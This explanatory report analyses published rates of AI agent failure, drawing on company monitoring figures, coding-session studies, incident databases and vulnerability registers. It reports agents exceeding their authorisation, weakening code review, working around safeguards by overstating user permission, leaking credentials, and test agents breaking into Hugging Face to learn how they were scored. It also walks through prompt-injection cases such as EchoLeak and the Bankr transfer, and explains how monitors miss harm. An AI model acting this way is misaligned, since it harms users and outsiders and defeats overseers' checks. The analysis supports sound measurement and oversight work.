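Measuring how often agents go wrong in ordinary work requires logs of that work. The companies that run agents hold nearly all of these logs and publish very little from them. Their published figures use different denominators, ranging from single tool calls to sessions that a safety system had already flagged as suspicious. Most of the figures count alarms or refusals, which may or may not be failures.

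### Serious harm in flagged Claude Code sessions

The closest thing to a published harm rate comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company took sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

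Serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Neither percentage applies to Claude Code sessions in general. An overall rate would need two more numbers:

share of all sessions with serious harm = (share flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions) + (share not flagged × harm rate among the rest)

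Anthropic published only the harm rate among flagged sessions. If the pipeline misses no serious harm and flags one manual session in 1,000, the 6.3% rate equals about 6 in 100,000 manual sessions. If it flags one in 100, the figure is 63 in 100,000. Missed cases could add more than either figure, because serious harm in one unflagged session in 1,000 would add about 100 in 100,000.

The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't explain what makes the pipeline flag a session. If a refusal by auto mode is enough, the flagged auto mode sessions would include many false alarms, which would lower the percentage with serious harm.

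The people in the two groups probably differed too. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen it. These users may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would make the 2.4% more impressive because longer sessions give more chances for something to go wrong. Even under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful action, because by June about half of active command-line users had set a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

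Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 7 as the threshold. But the company gives no session counts, so readers can't judge how likely the gap is to be chance. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions against 24, which is very unlikely to be chance, but with 100 in each they would mean about six against two, which could easily be chance.

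### Refused requests in OpenAI's Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask permission for anything else, such as contacting a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened inside OpenAI when a second model, Auto-review, began to decide on these requests in place of users.

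Of 10,000 actions used to illustrate the results, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

OpenAI measured approval rates of 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox and 99.93% for all actions. The second rate means seven refusals per 10,000 actions. The first gives nearly the same figure, 6.5 per 10,000, since 7.2% of actions needed review and Auto-review refused 0.9% of those.

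Some of the seven refused actions may have been harmless, and Codex carried out none of them. OpenAI measured the 99.1% on requests that users had already approved, so each refusal in that sample contradicts a user's approval. The user may have been careless, as most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers were, or the reviewing model may have been too strict. If the users were always right, Auto-review wrongly refuses 0.9% of harmless requests. That rate would produce six or seven refusals in 720, so false alarms could explain all seven.

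People also reject agents' proposals for ordinary reasons, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the proposal was dangerous. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Some refusals prevent real failures. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude. Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. Carrying it out would have been an authorisation failure by the definition used here, even though no attacker was involved.

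A count of refusals also leaves out harmful actions that the reviewer approves. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own initiative and approved the rest, about one in ten. It also doesn't review the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the user's own project. OpenAI says the ratios depend on the type of work and the sandbox settings, so another company's refusal rate could be quite different.

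OpenAI's security team collects some of the information needed to tell which alarms were failures. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Codex logs record the user's request, each approval decision and each tool's result. When security software reports unusual activity, an AI system uses these logs to help staff separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from cases that need escalation. OpenAI has not published the number of escalated cases per Codex session, which would be much closer to a failure rate than the refusals are.

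### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

Salesforce runs Agentforce, a platform on which other companies build agents, for example to answer customers' questions using sales records. Two members of its security staff, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), presented *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* at a conference in March 2026. They reported that their detector reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day on the platform to fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation, or at most one per 60,000 prompts.

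The detector monitors what agents do, such as how many database calls an agent makes in a session, how much of the data it opens and whether it touches fields agents rarely use. It never reads the prompts, which are customers' private data. According to a summary of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, it compares each session with past behaviour by the same user, agent and organisation, and raises an alert when the session differs enough.

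An unusual session may be legitimate. For example, an agent might read far more records on the day a company closes its annual accounts than on any other day. New agents have no history to compare with, and the speakers warned of extra noise during an agent's first 14 days. At the time of the talk, the team was still working out how to score past alerts as right or wrong, so the number of real attacks among the 30 is unknown.

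The team can also choose roughly how many alerts it gets by tuning the detection rules, as the speakers recommended. This makes sense for a team with limited time to investigate. But the alert count then partly reflects how many alerts the team can handle, and a stricter threshold could halve it without making any agent safer.

The alert rate also varies greatly depending on whether it is measured per prompt, agent or organisation. Salesforce monitors 55,000 organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. If every alert concerned a different agent and organisation, 30 alerts would be one in 60,000 prompts, one in 400 agents or one in 1,800 organisations. If alerts continued at the same daily rate and no agent had more than one, more than half of the agents would have had an alert within a year.

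### Opportunities for lasting harm

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much wider range of agents than the Claude Code figures do. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the data.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Most such emails are presumably correct and wanted, so the 0.8% measures how often a mistake would be hard to undo, not how often agents made one.

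A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because its manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. At least 27% of calls therefore probably had nobody involved, although a customer may review the agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

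Irreversible calls with no person involved matter most for lasting harm. If the two properties were independent, 0.8% × 27% = 0.2% of calls would have both, or about 2,200 in the sample. But they may well not be independent. Developers might require approval for actions that can't be undone, which would bring the share close to zero, or they might let agents send routine emails unattended, which could raise it to as much as 0.8%.

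The sample also mixes real work with tests. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved building hidden code to steal API keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, so a count of dangerous-looking calls would include researchers' tests. Because Anthropic can't reliably link API calls into sessions, it also can't tell whether 100 such calls came from 100 agents or from one long test.

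### Coding sessions that developers made public

Outside researchers can't read the companies' logs, but some developers publish their coding sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find episodes where the agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted, and the developer objected.

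The model first flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass removed almost half of them for lack of evidence, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 1,361 caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a software release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. If the 11 episodes all occurred in different sessions, they affected about one session in 1,900.

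Treating the 11 cases as a random count gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10 per 10,000 sessions, but labelling errors could matter more. The model's damage labels matched experts' labels on only 64% of the 100 episodes the researchers checked. If the model had wrongly put one in 1,000 of the milder episodes into the worst category, that would make 16 false cases, more than the 11 recorded. It could also have put serious cases into a milder category.

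The number of unauthorised actions also depends heavily on the definition. Agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 6,000 of the episodes (38%), but many of these violations were trivial, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. Agents did more than the developer had requested in about 1,600 episodes, some of which may be among those 6,000.

Tang and colleagues count only what developers objected to, so they miss anything a developer didn't notice, such as a key quietly sent to a stranger. None of their seven failure categories is prompt injection, so the study gives no rate for it. Developers who publish their sessions may also differ from companies working on private code.

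Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a model to judge 8,600 sessions against detailed written criteria instead of relying on complaints. A second model challenged every case the first rated severe. The sessions came from Transluce researchers' own work and from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions that also supplied about a quarter of Tang and colleagues' data.

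In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely weakened some form of monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or if the agent blatantly disobeyed. This definition is broader than the Tang study's category of hard-to-reverse damage, which helps explain why the rate is about 35 times as high.

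Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. But many sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken. If only half of all sessions had one, the rate among those sessions would be 3.8%.

Public records also show some leaked credentials, such as those GitGuardian found in commits made with Claude Code. *Agents in the Wild* counts 25,376 possible security problems of eight kinds, including credential leaks, on Moltbook, a social network for agents. One agent accounted for 8,118 of them (32%), so one person switching off one agent could lower a total like this by about a third.

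### Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents

A more recent figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two September versions of one model that Anthropic has since replaced. The company monitors agents that its employees use. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and one session can contain hundreds. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

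The rate covers only the cases that monitoring caught, and the summary doesn't give the number of completions. If there were 10 million, "fewer than 0.01%" could mean any number of cases below 1,000.

Even a large search can miss cases. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations for unauthorised access to outside systems, it found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had left out a set of records, which contained a fourth. The records came from tests rather than daily use, but an operator searching its production logs could also overlook some records.

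The published rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Alert | Prompts | under 0.2 |
| Anthropic, staff use | Safeguard worked around | Monitored completions | under 1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage that is hard to reverse | Public coding sessions | 5 |
| OpenAI, staff use | Refused action | Actions | 7 |
| Transluce | Review severely weakened | Public coding sessions | 190 |
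| Anthropic, auto mode | Serious harm not asked for | Flagged sessions | 240 |
| Anthropic, manual approval | Serious harm not asked for | Flagged sessions | 630 |

Much of this spread comes from measuring some rates per completion and others per session. Suppose a safeguard fails in one completion in 10,000 and a session has 200 completions. If the failures are independent, about 2% of sessions contain at least one, which is close to Transluce's 1.9%. Both rates could therefore be right for the same agent, even though one is about 200 times the other.

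None of the rows counts exposures to planted instructions, so these figures can't supply the number that controlled tests lack.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of these figures rely on software to flag actions that look wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the auto mode classifier. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful actions it allows, was 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted.

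Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. A million actions would then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Only 83 of the 4,083 flags (2%) are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just 0.4% of harmless actions, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 10,000 to 1. Assuming that a 0.4% false positive rate means 99.6% of flags are correct is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

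The share of correct flags depends on how common harm is. With the same error rates, 68% of flags would be right if one action in 100 were harmful, but only 0.2% if one in 100,000 were. A classifier that performs well on a test set full of attacks can therefore produce almost entirely false alarms in ordinary work. Nakibly and Babo had this problem on GitHub, where nearly all the items their classifier labelled as attacks were false alarms.

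False alarms also add up over a session. If each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996²⁶). Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal by auto mode, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Some of those refusals may have been correct, but the 10% figure isn't evidence of that, because false alarms alone could produce the same rate.

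### Correcting a flag rate

In principle, an operator can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate of harm. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, f the share that the detector flags, FP its false positive rate and FN its false negative rate. Flags come from harmful actions that the detector catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

f = p × (1 − FN) + (1 − p) × FP

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

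p = (f − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

In the example, f is 0.40826%, so p = (0.0040826 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004) = 0.0001. This matches the example's rate of one harmful action in 10,000.

The calculation works here only because the example assumes an exact false positive rate. Its numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in either one greatly changes the result. The next table keeps the flag rate at 0.40826% and varies the detector's error rates.

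| False positive rate | False negative rate | Estimated harmful actions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 17% | 13 |
| 0.39% | 17% | 2.2 |
| 0.40% | 17% | 1.0 |
| 0.41% | 17% | −0.2 |
| 0.50% | 17% | −11 |
| 0.40% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 0.40% | 30% | 1.2 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative. Anthropic's test can't measure the false positive rate that precisely. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 0.5%, so the estimate could be 13 per 10,000 or zero. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.5 million calls known to be harmless.

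The false negative rate affects the estimate far less, even though Anthropic measured it on only 52 cases. Across its 95% confidence interval, about 9% to 30%, the estimate varies only from 0.9 to 1.2. But the interval doesn't account for bias in how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. If the classifier also tends to miss those, its true false negative rate is higher.

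Measuring the classifier's false positive rate requires calls known to be harmless, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the 10,000 in its sample. If one real action in 10,000 is harmful, the sample should contain about one harmful call. If the classifier flags that call and the researchers assume that all real traffic is harmless, they count a correct flag as a false alarm. The measured false positive rate then equals the flag rate, and the formula returns zero however much harm there is.

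Public test data can have the same fault. According to *SWE-chat*, a benchmark for agent monitors uses sessions from the paper's dataset as its examples of harmless behaviour. If Transluce is right that 1.9% of the dataset's sessions contain a severe failure, and the benchmark's makers did not remove them, a monitor that catches those failures will have a higher false positive rate than one that misses them.

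Reviewing the flags avoids the subtraction. Two people judged 93% of a sample of Tang and colleagues' episodes to be genuine, so the team could estimate, without knowing the model's false positive rate, that about 15,000 of its 16,118 episodes were genuine. Anthropic must also have used a further check of this kind, or a far more precise detector, to reach its figure of fewer than one completion in 10,000, because a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate would flag about 40 harmless completions in every 10,000. However, reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot find the failures that the detector missed.

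## Incident lists and vulnerability registers

Some failures become public when a victim complains, a company admits them or a researcher writes about them. Several organisations collect these cases, and others record the software flaws that make some of them possible. The collections range from 44 entries to more than 100,000, largely because their rules for inclusion differ.

### How a case gets onto a list

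METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps the shortest list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. To be listed, an agent must have acted deliberately, so an accidental leak would not qualify, and a hijacking by planted text probably wouldn't either.

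The AI Incident Database accepts a much wider range of cases. It indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI systems, including deepfake scams and robotaxi crashes, and anyone can submit a report. By late November 2026, its numbering had reached 1846. Its *AI agent systems* page lists at least 73 incidents involving agents. Judging by their titles, they divide as follows.

| What the title describes | Incidents |
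|---|---|
| Attackers used AI agents or tools against someone else | 16 |
| An agent misbehaved during an evaluation | 11 |
| An agent deleted files, emails or a database, or tried to | 10 |
| An agent exposed credentials or private data | 6 |
| An outsider hijacked an agent | 2 |
| Other | 28 |

In the 16 cases in the first row, the agents did what their operators wanted, so these cases are not agent failures in the sense used here. Unauthorised actions are the most common of the three failures. They include the deletions, most of the evaluation cases and many of the 28 others, such as an email that an assistant sent without approval.

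The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news stories automatically and uses AI to label them. It held about 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November, up from the OECD's total of about 17,104 in August. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the monitor includes a Federal Reserve survey on financial risks and a United Nations meeting about autonomous weapons. Of the 16 newest entries in mid-November, the closest to an agent failure was about Google's Gemini assistant making emergency calls by mistake. The total is therefore almost useless for estimating how often agents fail.

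The security company Cyera built a list specifically of damage done by AI agents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from sources including the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, security news and online forums. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

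Their published categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. Of these cases, 22 (10%) concern exposed data or secrets, 59 concern weak access controls or agents that bypassed their limits, and 137 concern damage such as deleted databases and runaway bills. The last group includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which are not agents in the sense used here. Some cases are also based on only one user's report. In one, a user wrote on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency between two wallets when asked only to close one trading position.

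OWASP's 2026 report on agent security collects known flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks. This shows how many kinds of failure an injection can lead to, but it doesn't support the headline's claim that injection drives most failures in production.

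OWASP's incident data suggest that publicly recorded injections are uncommon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers a separate OWASP list of the top ten risks for language model applications, published in August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first because practitioners consider it the biggest risk, but it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. The count could also be low because attackers rarely attempt injections or because victims rarely notice them.

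A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw in a software product. A researcher or vendor reports the flaw, and an authorised organisation assigns the number. A flaw can receive a number even if nobody has exploited it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Most of these flaws are in ordinary software.

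For agents, OWASP counts security advisories, the notices a project publishes about its own flaws. The five agent projects with the most advisories have 118 between them, including 57 for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code. A high count may mean that a project has more flaws or that more people have looked for them.

| List | Total | Part closest to the three failures |
|---|---|---|
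| METR | 44 | At most 26 from outside METR's own evaluations |
| AI Incident Database, agent page | at least 73 | 2 hijackings, 6 exposures, many unauthorised actions |
| Cyera | 188 without an attacker | 22 exposures, possibly including some with an attacker |
| OECD | about 19,051 | Not counted separately |
| CVE register | over 100,000 in 2026 | Flaws only, whether or not anyone exploited them |

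Adding these totals would count some events several times, since Cyera drew on two of the other lists. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports already in the AI Incident Database, so it adds no new cases either. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases all of them missed, but that is much harder when some lists are compiled from others.

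### Five cases that differ in kind

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential documents. The instructions would then make Copilot put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, registered as CVE-2025-32711, and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak counts as a vulnerability but not as a known incident.

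In March 2026, attackers exploited a weakness in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models. According to Help Net Security's summary of the OWASP report, an automated attack program called hackerbot-claw stole the developers' publishing token and then published two versions with a hidden back door. People and automated systems downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours that these versions were available. The number of victims is probably lower, because one company's build system can download the same package many times. No agent had to obey planted text, so a count of prompt injections would leave this case out even though it put many agents' credentials at risk.

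Two of the 73 incidents were hijackings of agents in real use. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make the trading bot of the cryptocurrency company Bankr transfer $200,000 in tokens. In the other hijacking, someone exploited the agent that sorted incoming GitHub issues for the coding tool Cline and published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. The attacker reached the agent through the same kind of public channel that Nakibly and Babo searched for planted text.

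An agent can also leak secrets without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and exposed live credentials. It repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. This counts as credential leakage even if nobody misused the passwords.

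In the fifth case, an OpenAI agent working on a research task in June 2026 gained access without permission to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach affected one government service, but there is no public figure for how many people, if any, had their data exposed.

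### Tests that harmed outsiders

The Medicare agent was doing research for OpenAI, so it's debatable whether it counts as deployed. That is even more debatable for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they left the test environment and attacked the platform. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that they were trying to get the answers to the test. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

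The break-in happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't count as a failure of a deployed agent. It should be left out of a count of what happens to people who use agents. But a count of harm to outsiders should include it, because the agents compromised the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Many occurred during evaluations or research. The AI Incident Database lists similar OpenAI cases with real victims. One research agent exposed a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository, and a training agent used a key it found on GitHub to access a data service.

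A failure rate that counts failures from evaluations and training runs must also count those runs in the total. For example, dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by the number of customer Codex sessions would produce a meaningless rate.

It's also unclear how many events to count in each entry. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, although METR found that about 700 agents took part and Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions. Another entry covers 53 instances of OpenAI agents posting ChatGPT users' images on outside websites, and a third covers more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents exposed from hundreds of organisations.

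Automated labels can add to the confusion. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* lists breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. But the monitor classifies the event as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm has occurred yet, so a count of only the OECD's "incidents" would leave it out.

An incident list sorted by cause may need correcting, because even the people closest to an event may change their minds about what caused it. In July 2026, Anthropic said that three cases of Claude reaching real systems during security evaluations were closer to operational failures, meaning mistakes in how people had set up the tests. By August 31, it had found a fourth case and identified two alignment failures, meaning faults in the model's own behaviour, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026).

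Similar-looking cases can also have different causes. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that, for tests on the live internet, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents did not escape from anything. Some of the instructions were also misconfigured, but in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

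### How failures stay off the lists

A failure reaches a public list only if someone notices it, recognises that an agent was responsible and makes it public. The number of listed cases is therefore roughly:

listed cases = agents in use × failures per agent × share detected × share attributed to an agent × share disclosed

Suppose deployed agents have 1,000 failures in a year. If people detect half of these, trace 40% of the detected ones to an agent and disclose 10% of those, the lists will contain 20 cases, or 2% of the failures. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

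Incidents are hard to detect even for companies that look for them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's search of its evaluation records missed the fourth case because the company relied on an AI agent to do it. The incident happened in January, and Anthropic found the missing records in August while preparing them for METR. The same article describes ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another. Independent investigators had reported these sites to Reuters. The UK institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring its tests as they ran.

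Ordinary companies have even less chance of noticing a quiet leak. Halamish and Tokarev believe exposed secrets and excessive permissions are especially under-reported because they may cause no visible damage, whereas a deleted database stops a business from working. The 65 deletions and 22 exposures in Cyera's list may therefore reflect how noticeable each failure is as much as how often it happens.

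A victim who notices an intrusion may not know that an agent carried it out. As Ma and colleagues found with databases, a log can show only a valid account performing a permitted operation. Some titles in the AI Incident Database reflect this uncertainty. One describes an agent "appearing to originate from OpenAI" that tried to hack a US Department of Education website, and another describes agents linked to OpenAI that "may have contributed" to a Wikimedia outage. Prompt injection is even harder to establish because investigators need to find the planted text and show that the agent followed it.

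*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting systems don't collect enough information to understand agent incidents. It recommends structured records with details such as the user's prompts. News stories about leaked passwords rarely include these details, so someone compiling an incident list often can't tell a prompt injection from an agent's own mistake.

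Disclosure takes time even when the facts are known. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI followed five days later. Three days after that, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and legal reporting duties vary by place and type of incident.

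Companies that disclose more appear more often on the lists. Of METR's 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have no cases in that group, so the counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

### Why the number of cases rises

The lists have grown quickly. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. If companies used ten times as many agents and each failed as often as before, there would be ten times as many failures, so the rise does not show whether agents have become more or less reliable.

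More attention can have the same effect. In the invented example above, suppose the number of agents doubles and companies disclose 30% of the failures they have traced to an agent, up from 10%. The lists would then contain 120 cases, six times as many as before, even though the failure rate per agent has not changed.

More searching may have raised the number of agent incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database during 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July, numbered 1471 to 1618. Eight of them (5%) appear on the agent page, compared with at least 55 (24%) of the next 228 numbers, up to 1846. The increase followed the Hugging Face break-in, which led OpenAI to begin a broad review of its agents' activity and journalists to look for more cases. Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents from earlier evaluations also appeared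 in the database. Agents may also have failed more often over the same months, but the list doesn't provide a way to separate that from the extra searching.

Atherton warns against treating clusters in the database as measures of frequency. The May-to-July batch contains many cases from Kosovo because Atherton searched the country's local news for older incidents. Agent incidents could cluster in the same way if an editor spent a month reading complaints on GitHub.

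The dates can also mislead. The database dates three of Anthropic's evaluation incidents to July 30, 2026, the day the company announced them in a report, so a chart of cases by date would show a burst of failures on that day.

A flat count is no more reliable. METR's total was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, although the Hugging Face break-in had just become the best-known agent incident of the year. The total in the OECD's monitor is rising, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so growth in news coverage could account for much of the rise.

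### Flaws found and flaws exploited

A flaw that a researcher has demonstrated can be used in an attack, while an exploited flaw has already been used in at least one. Check Point Research's *RCE and API token exfiltration through Claude Code project files* describes a demonstrated flaw. Claude Code reads a settings file stored in each project, so that a team can share the same set-up. Anyone who can change the project can also change that file, and a malicious version could expose a developer's API key.

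Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficiently protected credentials in Claude Code* (2026) lists a medium-severity flaw, CVE-2026-21852. Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project. The entry reports that no public exploit is available, though an attacker could have written one privately.

The security company VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, according to Clubic. That share stayed about the same while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws must have more than doubled too.

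The 1.4% covers all kinds of software, not just agents. At that rate, one or two of the 118 advisories for the five agent projects would involve exploited flaws, but there is no evidence that attackers exploit agent flaws at the average rate. They might prefer agents because agents often hold credentials, or avoid them because older methods still work. Victims may also be less likely to recognise an attack on an agent, which would make the known share too low.

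Even a correct figure for agents would be a share of flaws and wouldn't show how many people each one harmed. An exploited flaw could have one victim or a million. The register also leaves out many failures that don't depend on a flaw in one product. For example, an assistant that emails the wrong file may be working as its developer built it. A vendor may also not accept that a finding is a vulnerability, as with AgentCore.

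### Minimum counts without a denominator

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure happens outside the laboratory. The Bankr transfer shows that an outsider's text can cost an agent's owner money, and the LiteLLM theft shows how a stolen publishing token can affect thousands of installations. Detailed accounts also show where a safeguard could have stopped the failure. For example, an agent can't leak passwords stored in environment variables if it has no access to those variables.

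Incident lists also give a minimum number of failures, provided that the entries are genuine and fit the definition. Cyera's 188 cases would mean at least 188 failures from September 2023 to May 2026, minus any duplicates, false reports or cases involving robotaxis. Such lists don't show how many more failures occurred, and a type of failure with no listed cases may still be common if it is hard to notice.

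None of these lists records how many agents were running, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If the 188 cases came from one million agents, and each case involved a different agent, at least one agent in about 5,300 had a failure. If they came from 100 million, the minimum would be about one in 530,000. An accurate count of agents would still give only a minimum, because nobody knows how many failures are missing from the list.

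The AI Incident Database has a single entry, number 1846, for credentials that Claude Code saved and that turned up in public repositories, whereas a scan of published packages gives a rate for similar leaks. Claude Code saves the commands a user has approved, including any keys in them, to a settings file inside the project. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that developers who publish the project as a package may publish that file too. Lakera's researchers scanned about 46,500 packages and found 428 with the file, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty packages contained live credentials, which is 0.06% of all the packages scanned and 7% of those with the file.

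## Surveys and security companies' figures

Surveys count how many organisations answered, so they can give the share that reported an incident, whereas incident lists have no such total. Several companies that sell security for AI agents paid for surveys of this kind in 2025 and 2026. The share of organisations that reported an agent incident ranges from 18% to 88%, far too wide a spread for sampling error to explain.

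### From 18% to 88%

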